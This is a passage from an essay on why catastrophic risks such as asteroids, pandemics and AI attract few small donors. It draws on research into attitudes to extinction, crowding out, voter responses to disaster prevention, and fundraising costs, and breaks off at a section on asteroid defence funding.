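People might also neglect these risks because they do not see what is special about extinction. One way to test this is the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the bigger loss was between the second and third, because survivors could rebuild, whereas extinction would end humanity's whole future. He thought most people would disagree and see the bigger loss between the first and second, which is right if the deaths themselves matter most.

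To test this, Schubert and colleagues asked participants to rank three outcomes, which were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst were then asked which difference was worse, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and everyone dying. Other participants read different versions. The table shows the share who chose the second difference.

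| Version | British participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and survival would lead to a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

The American result for infertility could be due to chance, but the other results differed clearly from those for the first version. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate suffering and rarely consider the distant future unless someone mentions it. The zebra version supports the point about immediate suffering, assuming that people feel less strongly about zebra deaths and so pay more attention to the loss of the species. This is in tension with mass numbing, since it implies that people feel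 a great deal for billions of human victims.

The researchers also tested 71 people who regarded reducing existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, as the most important cause. Among those who read the first version and ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 of 28 thought the step to extinction was worse. That belief may have led them to the cause, or they may equally have learned it there.

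Schubert and colleagues suggest that the public's view could partly explain why so little money goes to preventing extinction. That view may explain why arguments about future generations win few donors, but not why people give so little to prevent the deaths of billions of people now alive, which the same participants regard as terrible. In another of the experiments, 183 Americans rated how strongly they felt that human extinction needed to be prevented, averaging 6.0 on a seven-point scale. They also tended to rate government funding for preventing extinction as more important than funding for education or health care. Participants did not have to give anything up to answer this way, but their answers do not suggest indifference to extinction.

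### Dividing money among several risks

Donors who want to prevent extinction still have to choose between risks, and the best choice is not obvious. Humanity survives only if it survives every danger, so if the dangers are independent, its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving one danger and a 20% chance of surviving another, and that spending a whole budget on either would add ten percentage points to that chance. Spending it on the first would raise the chance of surviving both from 16% to 18%, while spending it on the second would raise it to 24%.

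| How the budget is used | Chance of surviving the first danger | Chance of surviving the second | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not spent | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| All on the first | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Half on each | 85% | 25% | 21.25% |
| All on the second | 80% | 30% | 24% |

The same ten points are worth four times as much against the second danger as against the first, so an even split wastes part of the budget.

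Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) worked out the general rule in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, assuming that each extra dollar spent on a danger adds the same amount to the chance of surviving it. Each danger's number is the current chance of surviving it divided by the amount the whole budget would add to that chance, which gives 8 for the first danger and 2 for the second. Money should go to the danger with the lower number until the two numbers are equal, and any money left over should be split evenly. Spending the whole budget on a danger raises its number by only 1, so the second danger should get everything here.

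Elga and colleagues give an example in which the chances of surviving two dangers are 40% and 4%. Raising the second from 4% to 9% does more good than raising the first from 40% to 80%, because it brings the chance of surviving both to 3.6% rather than 3.2%. If the same budget could buy either improvement or a proportional mixture, the best split would put 40% of the money toward the first danger and 60% toward the second, for a 3.92% chance of surviving both. This split comes from dividing each current chance by the gain the whole budget would buy, which gives 1 for the first danger and 0.8 for the second. Spending a fifth of the budget on the second danger makes the two ratios equal, and the rest is divided evenly.

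The researchers asked 2,072 Americans to imagine running an organisation with $100 million to divide among three such dangers. Participants rightly gave more to dangers that money could reduce more, but they divided the budget too evenly and gave too little to the dangers humanity was least likely to survive. They did no better when the instructions described chances of survival instead of chances of disaster, or when they learned how many times the full budget would multiply each chance.

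This mistake cannot explain why there are so few donors, because the participants already had money that they could spend only on preventing catastrophes. It also matters little when every danger is unlikely. If the chances of surviving two dangers are 99% and 99.9%, raising the first chance is worth only about 1% more than raising the second by the same number of percentage points. The mistake matters a lot for people who think that at least one catastrophe is fairly likely, as some AI researchers do.

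### The evidence from climate change

Summarizing earlier research, Schubert and colleagues list psychological distance among the reasons people fail to act on climate change. Climate researchers Anne van Valkengoed, Linda Steg and Goda Perlaviciute later challenged this common view. They reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that most people see climate change as close. Experiments that made it feel closer did not reliably lead people to do more about it.

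This is a serious objection, because researchers have tested the idea most thoroughly on climate change. If most people already think the danger is here, its distance cannot explain why they don't give or change their habits. Campaigners who make an asteroid or a pandemic feel closer may likewise leave people more worried but no more generous.

The objection shows only that making a danger feel close is not enough to make people act. They may still need to feel that it is close before anything else can persuade them. Climate change has a large protest movement and visible effects such as floods and heatwaves, while asteroid defence has neither, so the climate evidence cannot show how people respond to a danger they have never experienced in any form.

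### When experts say the danger is near

AI risk is a better test of whether distance in time or the lack of remembered examples does more to deter donors. Some leading researchers expect AI systems capable of escaping human control to exist within years, but nobody has lived through such a catastrophe. These forecasts should bring in donors if people ignored AI risk mainly because it seemed far off, but should make less difference on their own if the lack of examples is the greater obstacle.

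Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about dangers of this kind. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's summary of one of his lectures, says that the public usually worries more than experts about dangers that people have experienced and can easily recall. When a catastrophe has never happened, the public has to decide whether to believe the experts who can reason about it.

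*A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* describes research in which warnings had less effect on people who had already taken a risk without coming to harm. Even an early warning could become less effective after many safe experiences, which may be why workers ignore safety rules they once followed. The same could happen with AI, since someone who uses a chatbot every day without trouble has hundreds of safe experiences to weigh against one expert's warning. Those experiences are weak evidence of whether a much more capable system would be safe, but they may still be more persuasive than the warning. Forecasts that give dates could also weaken warnings, because each date that passes without a disaster is another safe experience.

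Elga and colleagues suggest that people may give priority to the most imminent dangers regardless of how likely they are, though they did not test this. If they are right, forecasts that dangerous AI will arrive soon could draw support to AI safety and away from asteroid defence. The growth in support for AI campaigns in autumn 2026 is consistent with that, but it could also have happened because organisers asked more people to join. A researcher could separate the two explanations by sending the same appeal to people who expect dangerous AI soon and to people who expect it much later, then comparing how much they give.

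## Third explanation: prevention gives the donor too little in return

Someone who believes a catastrophe is real and near may still leave others to pay for preventing it. Suppose a $100 million programme would lower everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, it would save 8,000 lives on average, or one for every $12,500 spent. A $100 gift pays for a millionth of the programme, so it saves 0.008 lives on average and cuts the donor's own risk of death by one in a trillion. If the donor values safety at $10 million per life, roughly the figure American regulators use, that reduction is worth a thousandth of a cent. Counting a hundred friends and relatives as well would raise the return to about a tenth of a cent.

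A tax changes the calculation because it makes everyone else pay too.

| How the programme gets its money | Cost to one person | Value of the extra safety to that person |
|---|---|---|
| One person gives $100 | $100 | $0.00001 |
| All 340 million Americans pay an equal tax | about $0.30 | $10 |

A selfish person would therefore vote for the tax and refuse to give the $100, without any inconsistency.

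However, if the self-interest behind free-riding decided who gave, nearly every charity would close. People who give to a food bank do not eat the food, and people who give to famine relief abroad get no extra safety. Donors must also care about other people or get some satisfaction from giving. A donor who cares about strangers has good reason to support the programme, because a $100 gift saves 0.008 lives, which are worth $80,000 at $10 million per life.

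### Andreoni's model

The economist James Andreoni gave the standard account of these other motives in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990). He suggested that donors may act from social pressure, guilt, sympathy or a simple desire for a "warm glow", as well as from altruism. In his model, a person's satisfaction depends on what they spend on themselves (*x*), the total that everyone gives to the cause (*G*), and their own gift (*g*). Someone with income *w* divides it between spending and giving, so *x* + *g* = *w*. If other people give *H*, then *G* = *g* + *H*.

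A pure altruist cares only about *x* and *G*. Adding the two equations gives *x* + *G* = *w* + *H*, so this person in effect divides a single sum, *w* + *H*, between private spending and the cause. If the government taxes the altruist $5 and gives it to the charity, *w* falls by $5 and *H* rises by $5. The sum stays the same, so the altruist still wants the charity to have the same total and gives $5 less to keep it there. Economists call this complete crowding out.

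The table shows an altruist who always wants to split the sum evenly.

| Situation | Own income (*w*) | Others' gifts (*H*) | Preferred total for the cause (*G*) | Own gift (*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $40 | $10 | $25 | $15 |
| A $5 tax goes to the charity | $35 | $15 | $25 | $10 |
| A rich donor gives an extra $5 | $40 | $15 | $27.50 | $12.50 |
| A rich donor gives an extra $30 | $40 | $40 | $40 | $0 |

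A rich donor's $5 reduces the altruist's gift by less than the tax does, because the altruist didn't have to pay the $5. But once the rich donor gives enough, the altruist stops giving.

If everyone were a pure altruist, the share of people who give would shrink towards zero as the population grew. Andreoni treated this prediction as a reason to doubt the pure altruism model, since it could hardly describe the American Red Cross or National Public Radio. The prediction does resemble the funding of abstract catastrophic risks, which attract few small donors.

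Warm glow can explain why the Red Cross keeps its small donors. If people also enjoy giving, their own gift, *g*, adds to their satisfaction directly. Paying a dollar in tax brings them no glow, so they reduce their gifts by less than a dollar, and crowding out is only partial. Someone who gives purely for the glow ignores other people's donations.

### Books for children after a fire

Earlier experiments on crowding out usually measured it at only one level of giving by others, which cannot show how much donors care about the good their money does and how much about the pleasure of giving. *Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2017) measured it at two levels. As a cause gets more money, each further dollar does less good, but giving it feels just as nice. If people have both motives, crowding out should therefore weaken as others give more.

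The researchers paired each of 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh with a different child whose home had burned. Each student made six decisions about how much to add, from a budget of $40 or $46, to a fixed sum from a foundation for books for the child. The foundation's sum differed between decisions, and the researchers carried out one of the six. Nobody else was buying the child books. On average, students gave $20.82.

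| Average fall in a student's gift for each extra dollar from the foundation | Foundation gives $4 to $10 | Foundation gives $28 to $34 |
|---|---|---|
| The student has a dollar less to spend, as with a tax | 97 cents | 82 cents |
| The student has the same amount to spend | 64 cents | about 42 cents |

Chance could explain why the 97 cents falls short of a dollar, but not why the 82 cents does. An experiment at the lower level alone would have suggested that the students were pure altruists. Crowding out was weaker at the higher level, as the model with both motives predicts, although the evidence for this is somewhat weak in the first row (p = 0.07).

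Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues also estimated how much weight the students gave to each motive. Warm glow accounted for only about 3% of the combined weight. Looking at students individually, they classed 37 as pure altruists, 33 as having both motives and eight as giving only for warm glow. Even so, the average weights imply that this small amount of warm glow would keep a student with $40 giving about $2, however much the foundation gave.

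That figure goes well beyond the amounts in the experiment, and the students had unusual control over the outcome. Each could decide how many books a particular child got, which nobody who gives $20 to asteroid defence can do. In the American Economic Association interview *Why do people give?* (2017), Vesterlund said she would be very surprised if the balance of motives were the same for Harvard, a local food shelter and education in Africa. Other experiments have found anything from no crowding out to complete crowding out, and one by Catherine Eckel and colleagues found both, depending on how the researchers presented the tax.

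### Where the glow comes from

Since warm glow does not depend on what a gift achieves, giving $20 to asteroid defence should feel as good as giving $20 to a food bank. The asteroid gift might even be easier to attract, because a donor who gives only for the glow does not mind if the money is unlikely to make a difference. Warm glow alone therefore cannot explain why the public supports food banks and neglects asteroid defence.

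The explanation also depends on what produces the glow. EconPort's *Impure Altruism and Warm Glow*, an economics handbook, lists prestige, friendship and respect among the things Andreoni thought donors might want. Donors might also want thanks and visible results. A food bank can offer all of these, since its staff thank donors, its shelves fill up, and neighbours approve. An asteroid group can send a thank-you letter or print its donors' names just as easily, so a lack of thanks would be the group's own fault. But it would have more trouble providing visible results and the approval of neighbours.

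Researchers disagree about how much recognition matters. Francisco Alpizar and colleagues found in 2008 that people gave 25% more in public than in private. In *Factors impacting effective altruism*, Chan and Feldman asked Americans to make hypothetical choices about dividing money between charities. They expected participants to prefer public giving, but participants preferred to give anonymously. The two findings could both hold if people think it improper to want credit for a gift but still give more when someone is watching. Neither is strong evidence that asteroid defence lacks donors because it offers no prestige.

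The economists Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood ran an experiment with 21,643 past donors to Freedom from Hunger to test whether donors respond to evidence of results. The charity combined small loans with training for poor women, and a randomised trial in Peru had found that the programme improved their businesses. Some donors received a story about one woman the charity had helped, and others received the same story with a new last paragraph describing the scientific evidence.

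On average, the evidence made no difference. But J-PAL's *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment*, a summary by a research centre that promotes randomised trials, reports that large and small donors responded differently. People who had previously given $100 or more gave $12.98 more than the comparison group's average of $92.17. People who had given less than $100 became 1.4 percentage points less likely to give at all, from a base of 27.5%.

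The researchers suggest that large donors care more about what their gift achieves, and that analysis distracts small donors from the feelings that usually prompt them to give. This would help explain why people who work on catastrophic risks, who rely heavily on analysis, have attracted rich donors and few others. But when an experiment has no overall effect, differences between groups are often due to chance. Even if this difference is real, about 26% of small donors still gave after they received the evidence, and losing donors at that rate would make little difference to an asteroid group.

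A group that prevents a pandemic cannot point to anyone whose life it saved. The letters also could not test how this harder problem affects giving, because Freedom from Hunger could point to women whose businesses had improved.

### Success that nobody sees

When a levee holds, the streets behind it stay dry, and the people who live there may never learn that anyone protected them. To test whether voters reward prevention, Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with votes for the president's party in more than 3,000 American counties over five elections from 1988 to 2004.

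Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief, raising its vote share in a county by about 0.77 percentage points when relief there rose from $1 to $10 per person. Spending on preparedness won no votes, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

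One possible reason is that voters cannot see how bad a disaster would have been without the preparations. Another is that they cannot tell which president deserves the credit. But voters did not reward projects even when they began and ended within one presidential term, and larger projects won no more votes than smaller ones.

Voters did reward payments made directly to them, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. They did not reward relief that benefited a whole community, such as money to clear debris. Residents can easily see workers clearing debris after a storm, so it seems unlikely that preparedness failed to win votes only because it is invisible. The result fits the idea that people want something in return. However, donors give money rather than receive it, and food banks don't pay their donors either. A preference for direct payments therefore cannot explain why people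 give to food banks and not to asteroid defence.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't value prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% said the government should put prevention first, and 20% said relief. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Raising spending on prevention increased a governor's support 3.3 times as much as raising spending on relief. A second survey in 2023, when Covid was less prominent, again found that most people put prevention first.

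Gilens and colleagues think voters fail to reward preparedness because they seldom hear about it, whereas relief follows a disaster that is already in the news. Politicians may also underestimate how much voters care about preparedness. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a 2035 Initiative brief on research by Sarah Anderson and colleagues, reports that legislators typically think people care more about help after a disaster.

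The survey respondents were judging imaginary governors and had nothing at stake, but the results of actual votes are similar. Of 11 state referendums that legislatures had put on the ballot to pay for disaster preparedness, voters approved 82%, compared with 75% of all such referendums. The gap amounts to only about one referendum, and some of the 11 votes followed a recent disaster. Still, the results suggest that spending on prevention is no less popular than other spending.

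This popularity is consistent with free-riding, because a voter who approves a flood-control bond knows that every other taxpayer will share the cost, while a donor who sends $100 has no such assurance. Free-riding also fits the high priority Americans gave to government funding against extinction in Schubert and colleagues' survey. But many people who want the government to help the poor also give to food banks. Free-riding can keep donors away from a cause only if they get little in return for giving to it.

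### Whether a rich funder drives small donors away

A rich funder could make free-riding more tempting. Suppose a foundation has decided to top up an asteroid group's budget to $5 million, however much others give. A $20 gift would buy no extra telescope time and would only save the foundation $20. Someone who cares only about results would do better to give elsewhere. If the foundation gives a fixed grant that leaves useful work unfunded, the $20 still does some good, and the donor has less reason to stop giving.

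But a rich funder can also attract donors. Karlan and List (2018), in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations*, tested letters that promised to match people's gifts to TechnoServe, an international charity that works to reduce poverty. The letters raised more when they named the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation as the source of the matching money than when they described the donor as anonymous. Karlan and List argue that potential donors don't know how good such a charity is, and that a grant from a well-known foundation suggests experts have checked it.

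J-PAL reports that the promise of matching money raised the share of people who gave by 80%. Without a match, 0.5% gave, so the match brought in about 40 more donors per 10,000 letters. Donors did not give more on average. Karlan and List (2014) reported in an earlier version of the paper that the effect of naming the foundation lasted after the matching period ended, which suggests that people were responding to more than the chance to multiply their gift.

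These results do not rule out crowding out, because a match gives small donors an incentive that an ordinary grant may not. Under a match, a small gift brings in extra money from the foundation, but it does not when a foundation has already covered the budget. The named and anonymous donors both offered a match, so comparing them still shows that people did not avoid a charity because Gates supported it, and that his foundation's name attracted some of them. The effect was strongest among people who had already given to other poverty charities that the Gates Foundation supported. A funder the public does not know or trust might therefore not attract any donors.

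Rich funders can also pay the administrative costs that small donors dislike. Chan and Feldman found that people preferred charities whose administrative costs another donor had covered, and Uri Gneezy and colleagues found in 2014 that this increased both the number of gifts and the total amount given. If a patron paid an asteroid group's salaries and rent, the group could promise small donors that all of their money would go to telescopes.

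Crowding out also requires people to know that the funder exists. Someone who has never heard of a group that studies engineered viruses cannot have decided to leave its funding to a billionaire. Large grants may discourage well-informed donors who compare organisations' budgets, but they do not explain well why millions of people have never considered giving to these causes.

### The wish to make a sure difference

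Other donors avoid funding catastrophe prevention because they want to know that their own money will help someone. Suppose a donor will give $1 million over a lifetime. If a malaria charity can save a life for $5,000, the money would save 200 people. The same money might instead give a research group one chance in 10,000 of preventing a disaster that would kill 20 million. That would save 2,000 lives on average, ten times as many as the malaria charity, but the money would almost certainly achieve nothing.

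One argument is that choosing the malaria charity is selfish, because the donor puts the satisfaction of having made a difference ahead of the people who need help. The people saved would not care whose gift saved them. Suppose 10,000 such donors each paid for a separate project with an independent chance of preventing the disaster. Together they would have a 63% chance of preventing it and would save 12.6 million lives on average. If they all gave to the malaria charity instead, they would save 2 million, so far more people may die when every donor insists on making a sure difference.

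This criticism is fair if the donor believes the odds and chooses bed nets for the satisfaction. In Andreoni's terms, such a donor gives up lives for warm glow. But a donor who chooses bed nets because they doubt the odds is not being selfish. Trials have measured how well bed nets work, whereas the one in 10,000 is a guess. If the true chance is one in a million, the research would save only 20 lives on average, and bed nets would be the better choice.

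Donors sometimes defend choosing the malaria charity over the research as ordinary caution. People have good reason to be cautious with their own money, since losing half of it hurts more than gaining the same amount helps. That reasoning doesn't apply to saving lives, because the two-hundredth person saved matters as much as the first. A person who is cautious on humanity's behalf should also find prevention attractive, much as homeowners insure against fires that will probably never happen. Caution favours the research unless avoiding a wasted gift matters more to the donor than avoiding the disaster.

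Donors can also give to more than one cause. Chan and Feldman found that people liked to spread their money across charities even when this made their giving less efficient. Such a donor could give $90 to fight malaria and $10 to asteroid defence. A wish for certainty might therefore keep gifts to asteroid defence small, but it does not explain why most people give nothing.

People give $20 to cancer research even though it is very unlikely to decide whether a new treatment succeeds. But cancer charities offer donors other rewards, such as sponsored runs with friends and ribbons that colleagues recognise. If those rewards help to keep people giving, asteroid defence may have few donors partly because nobody has organised similar events for it.

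## Fourth explanation: these fields gave the public nothing to do

Muscular dystrophy affects about six children in 100,000, and cystic fibrosis about 20 people in 100,000, yet charities for these diseases have been among the largest health charities in the United States. Few of their donors can have known anyone with either disease. *Generosity and Philanthropy* (Bekkers and Wiepking, 2007), a review of almost 500 studies, suggests that money may go to the causes with the best marketers rather than to those in greatest need.

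If marketing can do that for a rare disease, a lack of it might explain why asteroid defence has so few donors. On this view, people will give money and time to almost any respectable cause once an organisation asks them, gives them something to do and keeps in touch. Asteroid defence, pandemic preparedness and AI safety had few organisations that did this. Few people were asked to help, so the public's absence is poor evidence of indifference.

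### Organisation is scarcer than worry

Sociologists once explained protest movements mainly by discontent, assuming that people organise when conditions become bad enough. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, argued that discontent explains little, because most societies have plenty of it at any time and most of it never produces a movement. Money, staff and people whose job is to put them to use are scarcer. This approach became known as resource mobilisation theory.

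McCarthy and Zald distinguished a movement's adherents, who agree with its aims, from its constituents, who give it money or time. By this definition, the Americans who told Schubert and colleagues that humanity needs to prevent its own extinction were adherents, but hardly anyone had tried to turn them into constituents. An organisation can also make free-riding less attractive by offering members something non-members don't get, such as a magazine or a monthly meeting.

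The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society describes two versions of the theory. In one, outside elite sponsors supply the money, organisation and leadership, and in the other these come from the grassroots. AI safety had elite sponsors, but they mostly funded research, training and policy work, and seldom funded recruiting the public.

But organisation cannot be the full explanation. According to a reading list for *Soc 924*, a sociology course at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, many hypotheses in the 1977 article assume that only resources matter, and some of them are "clearly wrong" while others are "quite useful". Public broadcasting illustrates why discontent matters too. Anyone can listen without paying, but American stations have asked their listeners for money for decades. In 2025 the federal government cut their funding. M+R, a consultancy that collected data from 180 American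 nonprofits, found that public broadcasters' online income rose by an average of 37% that year, compared with 15% for nonprofits in general. Their income from email more than doubled, although their mailing lists grew by only 12%.

The stations had been asking for donations all along, so the threat must have made the difference. But they could raise money from alarmed listeners within months because they already had the listeners' addresses, whereas an asteroid group with no mailing list would have had nobody to write to.

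### How much asking explains

Bekkers and Wiepking (2011), in *A literature review of empirical studies of philanthropy*, list being asked as one of eight mechanisms that drive giving. In the 2007 version of their review, they report that 85% of gifts in a 1996 American survey and 86% in a 2002 Dutch survey followed a request. A 1977 experiment found that people were more likely to give when somebody asked them than when they merely had the opportunity.

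Most gifts need a request, but the survey figures make asking look more effective than it is. Some of those donors would have given anyway, and charities send more requests to people who have given before. The figures also leave out refusals. Bekkers and Wiepking describe rejection as the standard response to an appeal, and the typical nonprofit in M+R's study received about one gift for every 2,000 fundraising emails.

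About half of Americans could not remember being asked to give, according to GivingTuesday's *Resilient Generosity*, a report on its 2025 surveys. It estimates that more outreach could bring in another $19 billion to $46 billion a year. It also reports that 87% of those asked gave money, but that figure covers only people who had responded to the request, so it does not measure how often asking works. The half who could not remember being asked may also include people who delete appeals unread, who are probably not promising donors.

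Other people say they would welcome more requests. Give.org's *Openness to Solicitation* (2026) found that in December 2025, 42% of respondents were open to approaches from charities, including 28% who said they might give more if asked. Younger people were more open than older ones. Saying this to a pollster is easy, but even if only a tenth of such people meant it, they would number in the millions.

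Churches may receive so much partly because they ask every week. In most surveys, people who attend church give more, but Bekkers and Wiepking note that the difference often disappears in experiments that offer everyone the same chance to give in a non-religious setting. In the Netherlands, Protestants give more to religion because they receive more requests and because other church members expect it of them. An asteroid group could request money by letter, but the recipient would have no fellow members who expect a donation.

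### What brings volunteers and keeps them

In 1964, civil rights groups recruited students to spend the summer registering Black voters in Mississippi, where they risked beatings and murder. The sociologist Doug McAdam later compared the applicants who went with those who withdrew. Both groups held similar views and seemed committed, but those who went belonged to more organisations and were more likely to have close friends who were going.

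Volunteers also need a reason to stay. The psychologists Gil Clary, Mark Snyder and colleagues found in the 1990s that volunteers were more satisfied, and more inclined to continue, when the work gave them what they had come for, such as company, new skills or a chance to act on their beliefs. Belonging also seems to help. GivingTuesday found that 72% of people with a strong sense of community belonging had recently given money, goods or time, compared with 65% of people overall. But people may feel they belong because they volunteer.

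A food bank can offer volunteers a clear task and the company of friends. Asteroid defence offers less, because although an amateur with a good telescope can help track newly discovered asteroids, the work takes skill and is often solitary. Political campaigning is easier to share out, because anyone can hand out leaflets or ring a legislator's office. Volunteers can also see that their effort works, for example when a bill passes.

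People are much more willing to act for a cause than to give it money, at least when asked by email. In M+R's study of nonprofits, 1.4% of recipients typically responded to emails that asked them to take an action such as writing to a politician, 28 times the rate for emails that asked for money. Only 0.34% of those who acted went on to donate on the page that followed. At these rates, an email asking 100,000 people to act would produce about 1,400 actions and five gifts, while an email asking them for money would produce about 50 gifts. A field that gives people something to do may therefore have many helpers long before it raises much money from them.

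### A problem for experts

For most of its history, AI safety had little for untrained people to do. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace this partly to how the field's founders described the problem. The field grew out of small intellectual communities interested in rational thinking and humanity's distant future. Its early organisations understood that AI could endanger everyone, but they concentrated on the technical problem of making a very capable system reliably pursue human aims. Campos and Schiff argue that if progress depends on advanced computer science, the public can do less to help than in a movement that asks people to eat less meat, recycle or march.

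Climate and animal welfare campaigners presented their causes as social problems early on, which gave them tactics that AI safety lacked. Campos and Schiff describe how Henry Spira, an animal campaigner with few resources, used advertisements and demonstrations to threaten the reputations of companies such as Revlon and McDonald's while talking to their employees about changes the companies could make. They also mention the "radical flank effect", in which radical activists make a company or government more willing to negotiate with moderate ones. Researchers still disagree about whether radicals help or harm a cause overall. These tactics need people who will make trouble in public, and AI safety had few of them.

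Campos and Schiff wrote that the largest AI safety movement was very small and consisted overwhelmingly of experts. The campaigns of autumn 2026 have made that description outdated, which suggests that nothing in the subject had kept the public away. Climate science is also highly technical, and the climate movement has found work for millions of people who never studied physics.

The argument applies less well to asteroids. Climate and animal campaigners have companies to blame and habits to change, and AI campaigners at least have the companies. Asteroid campaigners have neither, because people don't cause the risk. They could ask the public for money or for letters supporting NASA's budget, but they would struggle to find much else to ask for.

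### Why specialists kept quiet

Some specialists in biosecurity, the field that tries to prevent engineered and natural pandemics, have not sought public support because they fear that a campaign would help people who want to start a pandemic. To alarm donors, it might have to explain how someone could cause one. These specialists can point to a 1999 memo in which Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that his group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. That is a good reason to keep details secret, but a charity can raise money for better masks or cleaner indoor air without describing any virus.

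Another worry is that a popular movement would make the issue partisan. Preventing catastrophes takes decades and needs support from whichever party is in power, and climate change has become one of the most divisive issues in American politics. People with this worry would rather talk quietly to officials from both parties than organise a march that only one party joins. They may be right about marches, but staying quiet doesn't prevent a partisan fight if a politician or a company starts one. Disaster prevention also already has support on both sides, since most Trump voters in Gilens and colleagues' survey put it ahead of relief.

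Many specialists also think their field needs expertise more than small gifts or volunteers. Campos and Schiff report that funders struggle to hire people who know enough about machine learning to judge proposals, and that a breakthrough can make a whole line of research obsolete. An untrained volunteer might take up an expert's time, and a donor with $20 could not tell a good project from a bad one. But donors to cancer research can't judge grant proposals either. They leave that to the charity's scientists, whose time their gifts help pay for.

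A strategy aimed at elites can also work without many supporters. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Campos and Schiff attribute much of its news coverage to the heads of leading AI companies, who signed it. Signatures from a thousand unknown people would probably have attracted less attention.

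### What a small donor costs

The most practical reason not to appeal to the public is that small gifts are expensive to raise. *Pyrrhic Fundraising*, an older article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that British charities got back 39 cents within a year for every dollar they spent on direct mail. An American consultant told the magazine that some nonprofits spent as much as $300 to find one new donor.

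Online advertising can do better. According to M+R's *2025 Benchmarks Infographic* (2025), nonprofits in 2024 typically spent $106 on advertising with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, for each donation it brought in. The average one-time gift was $126. Of the previous year's first-time donors, 23% gave again, as did 62% of its longer-standing donors.

Suppose an asteroid group spends $10,600 on these advertisements and gains 100 new donors, who each give once a year until they stop. The table shows what the group receives if the donors give the average amount, and if they give $25.

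| Year | Donors still giving | Income at $126 each | Income at $25 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $12,600 | $2,500 |
| 2 | 23 | $2,900 | $575 |
| 3 | 14 | $1,800 | $355 |
| 4 | 9 | $1,110 | $220 |
| 5 | 5 | $690 | $140 |
| Total | | $19,100 | $3,790 |

With average gifts, the group ends up $8,500 ahead after five years. With $25 gifts, it loses about $6,800. To break even, it needs an average gift of about $70, or about $40 if it finds its donors through search advertising, which cost $61 per donation. But search advertising works best for causes that people already look for, and few people search for asteroid charities.

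The real result would probably be worse. Some of the donations behind the $106 figure came from people who had given before, so a new donor costs more than that. An unknown group would have to spend more than an established charity, and the example leaves out the wages of whoever runs the campaign. NonProfit PRO's *Fundraising Growth in 2025 Continues to Mask a Shrinking Donor Base* also reports that the number of new donors fell sharply in 2025.

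Monthly giving makes it easier to recover the cost of finding a donor. In M+R's newer study, 71% of monthly donors were still giving after a year, and slightly more than half after two. Someone who gives $10 a month gives $120 in a year, which would cover the $106, although monthly donors may cost more to find.

So cost is a good reason not to buy advertisements to attract $25 gifts, but it would not have stopped a patient organisation from building a base of $100-a-year donors. It may still explain why a group with a rich patron never tried, since five years of effort would earn it only $8,500 in this example.

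### Did the silence come first?

These fields may have asked the public for little because they expected it to refuse, rather than because nobody thought of asking. They had some grounds for expecting refusal. Bekkers and Wiepking cite surveys in which people who thought the government should deal with a need were no more likely to give if they knew about it. Many people surely think the government should deal with asteroids.

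Supporters of the fourth explanation can answer that few groups asked the public for help on any scale before they turned to governments and rich patrons. The claim that the public has little demand for ways to help is therefore a guess, though perhaps a good one.

Even when asked, the public may not have been willing to give enough to fund work on asteroids. The B612 Foundation, a nonprofit, sought donations for a space telescope to find them and raised far too little. But an appeal for money alone tests only part of the explanation, because it gives people nothing to do except donate.

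The growth of PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems, is evidence for this explanation, because the group gives ordinary people ways to take part. But AI also became much more capable and more prominent in the news over the same period, so the group may also have grown because people became more worried.

A campaign could run an experiment in 40 towns where people are about equally worried about a risk. It could send organisers to 20 of them, chosen at random, and compare the numbers of donors and volunteers in the two groups immediately and a year later.

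## Asteroid defence: a public appeal that failed and a government that paid

The history of asteroid defence is a rougher test. In 2012 a charity asked donors to pay for a telescope to do a job Congress had already given to NASA, so donations and taxes could both fund the same work.

### An order without money

NASA began a regular search for dangerous asteroids in 1998, aiming first to find those at least a kilometre across, which could cause damage worldwide. In 2005 Congress set NASA a harder goal: to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020. But Congress provided no money for the work, as Dreier (2019) notes in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*. For the next few years NASA spent under $4 million a year on the search, less than its headquarters staff spent on travel.

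By 2015 telescopes on the ground had nonetheless found about 90% of the largest asteroids, and none of these was on course to hit the Earth, according to Scientific American's *Private-Sector Plan to Spot Earth-Threatening Asteroids Struggles to Launch*. But astronomers had found only 565 of the asteroids about 50 metres across, out of as many as 520,000. An asteroid that size can destroy a city, and one hits the Earth every 500 years or so.

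### A telescope funded like a museum

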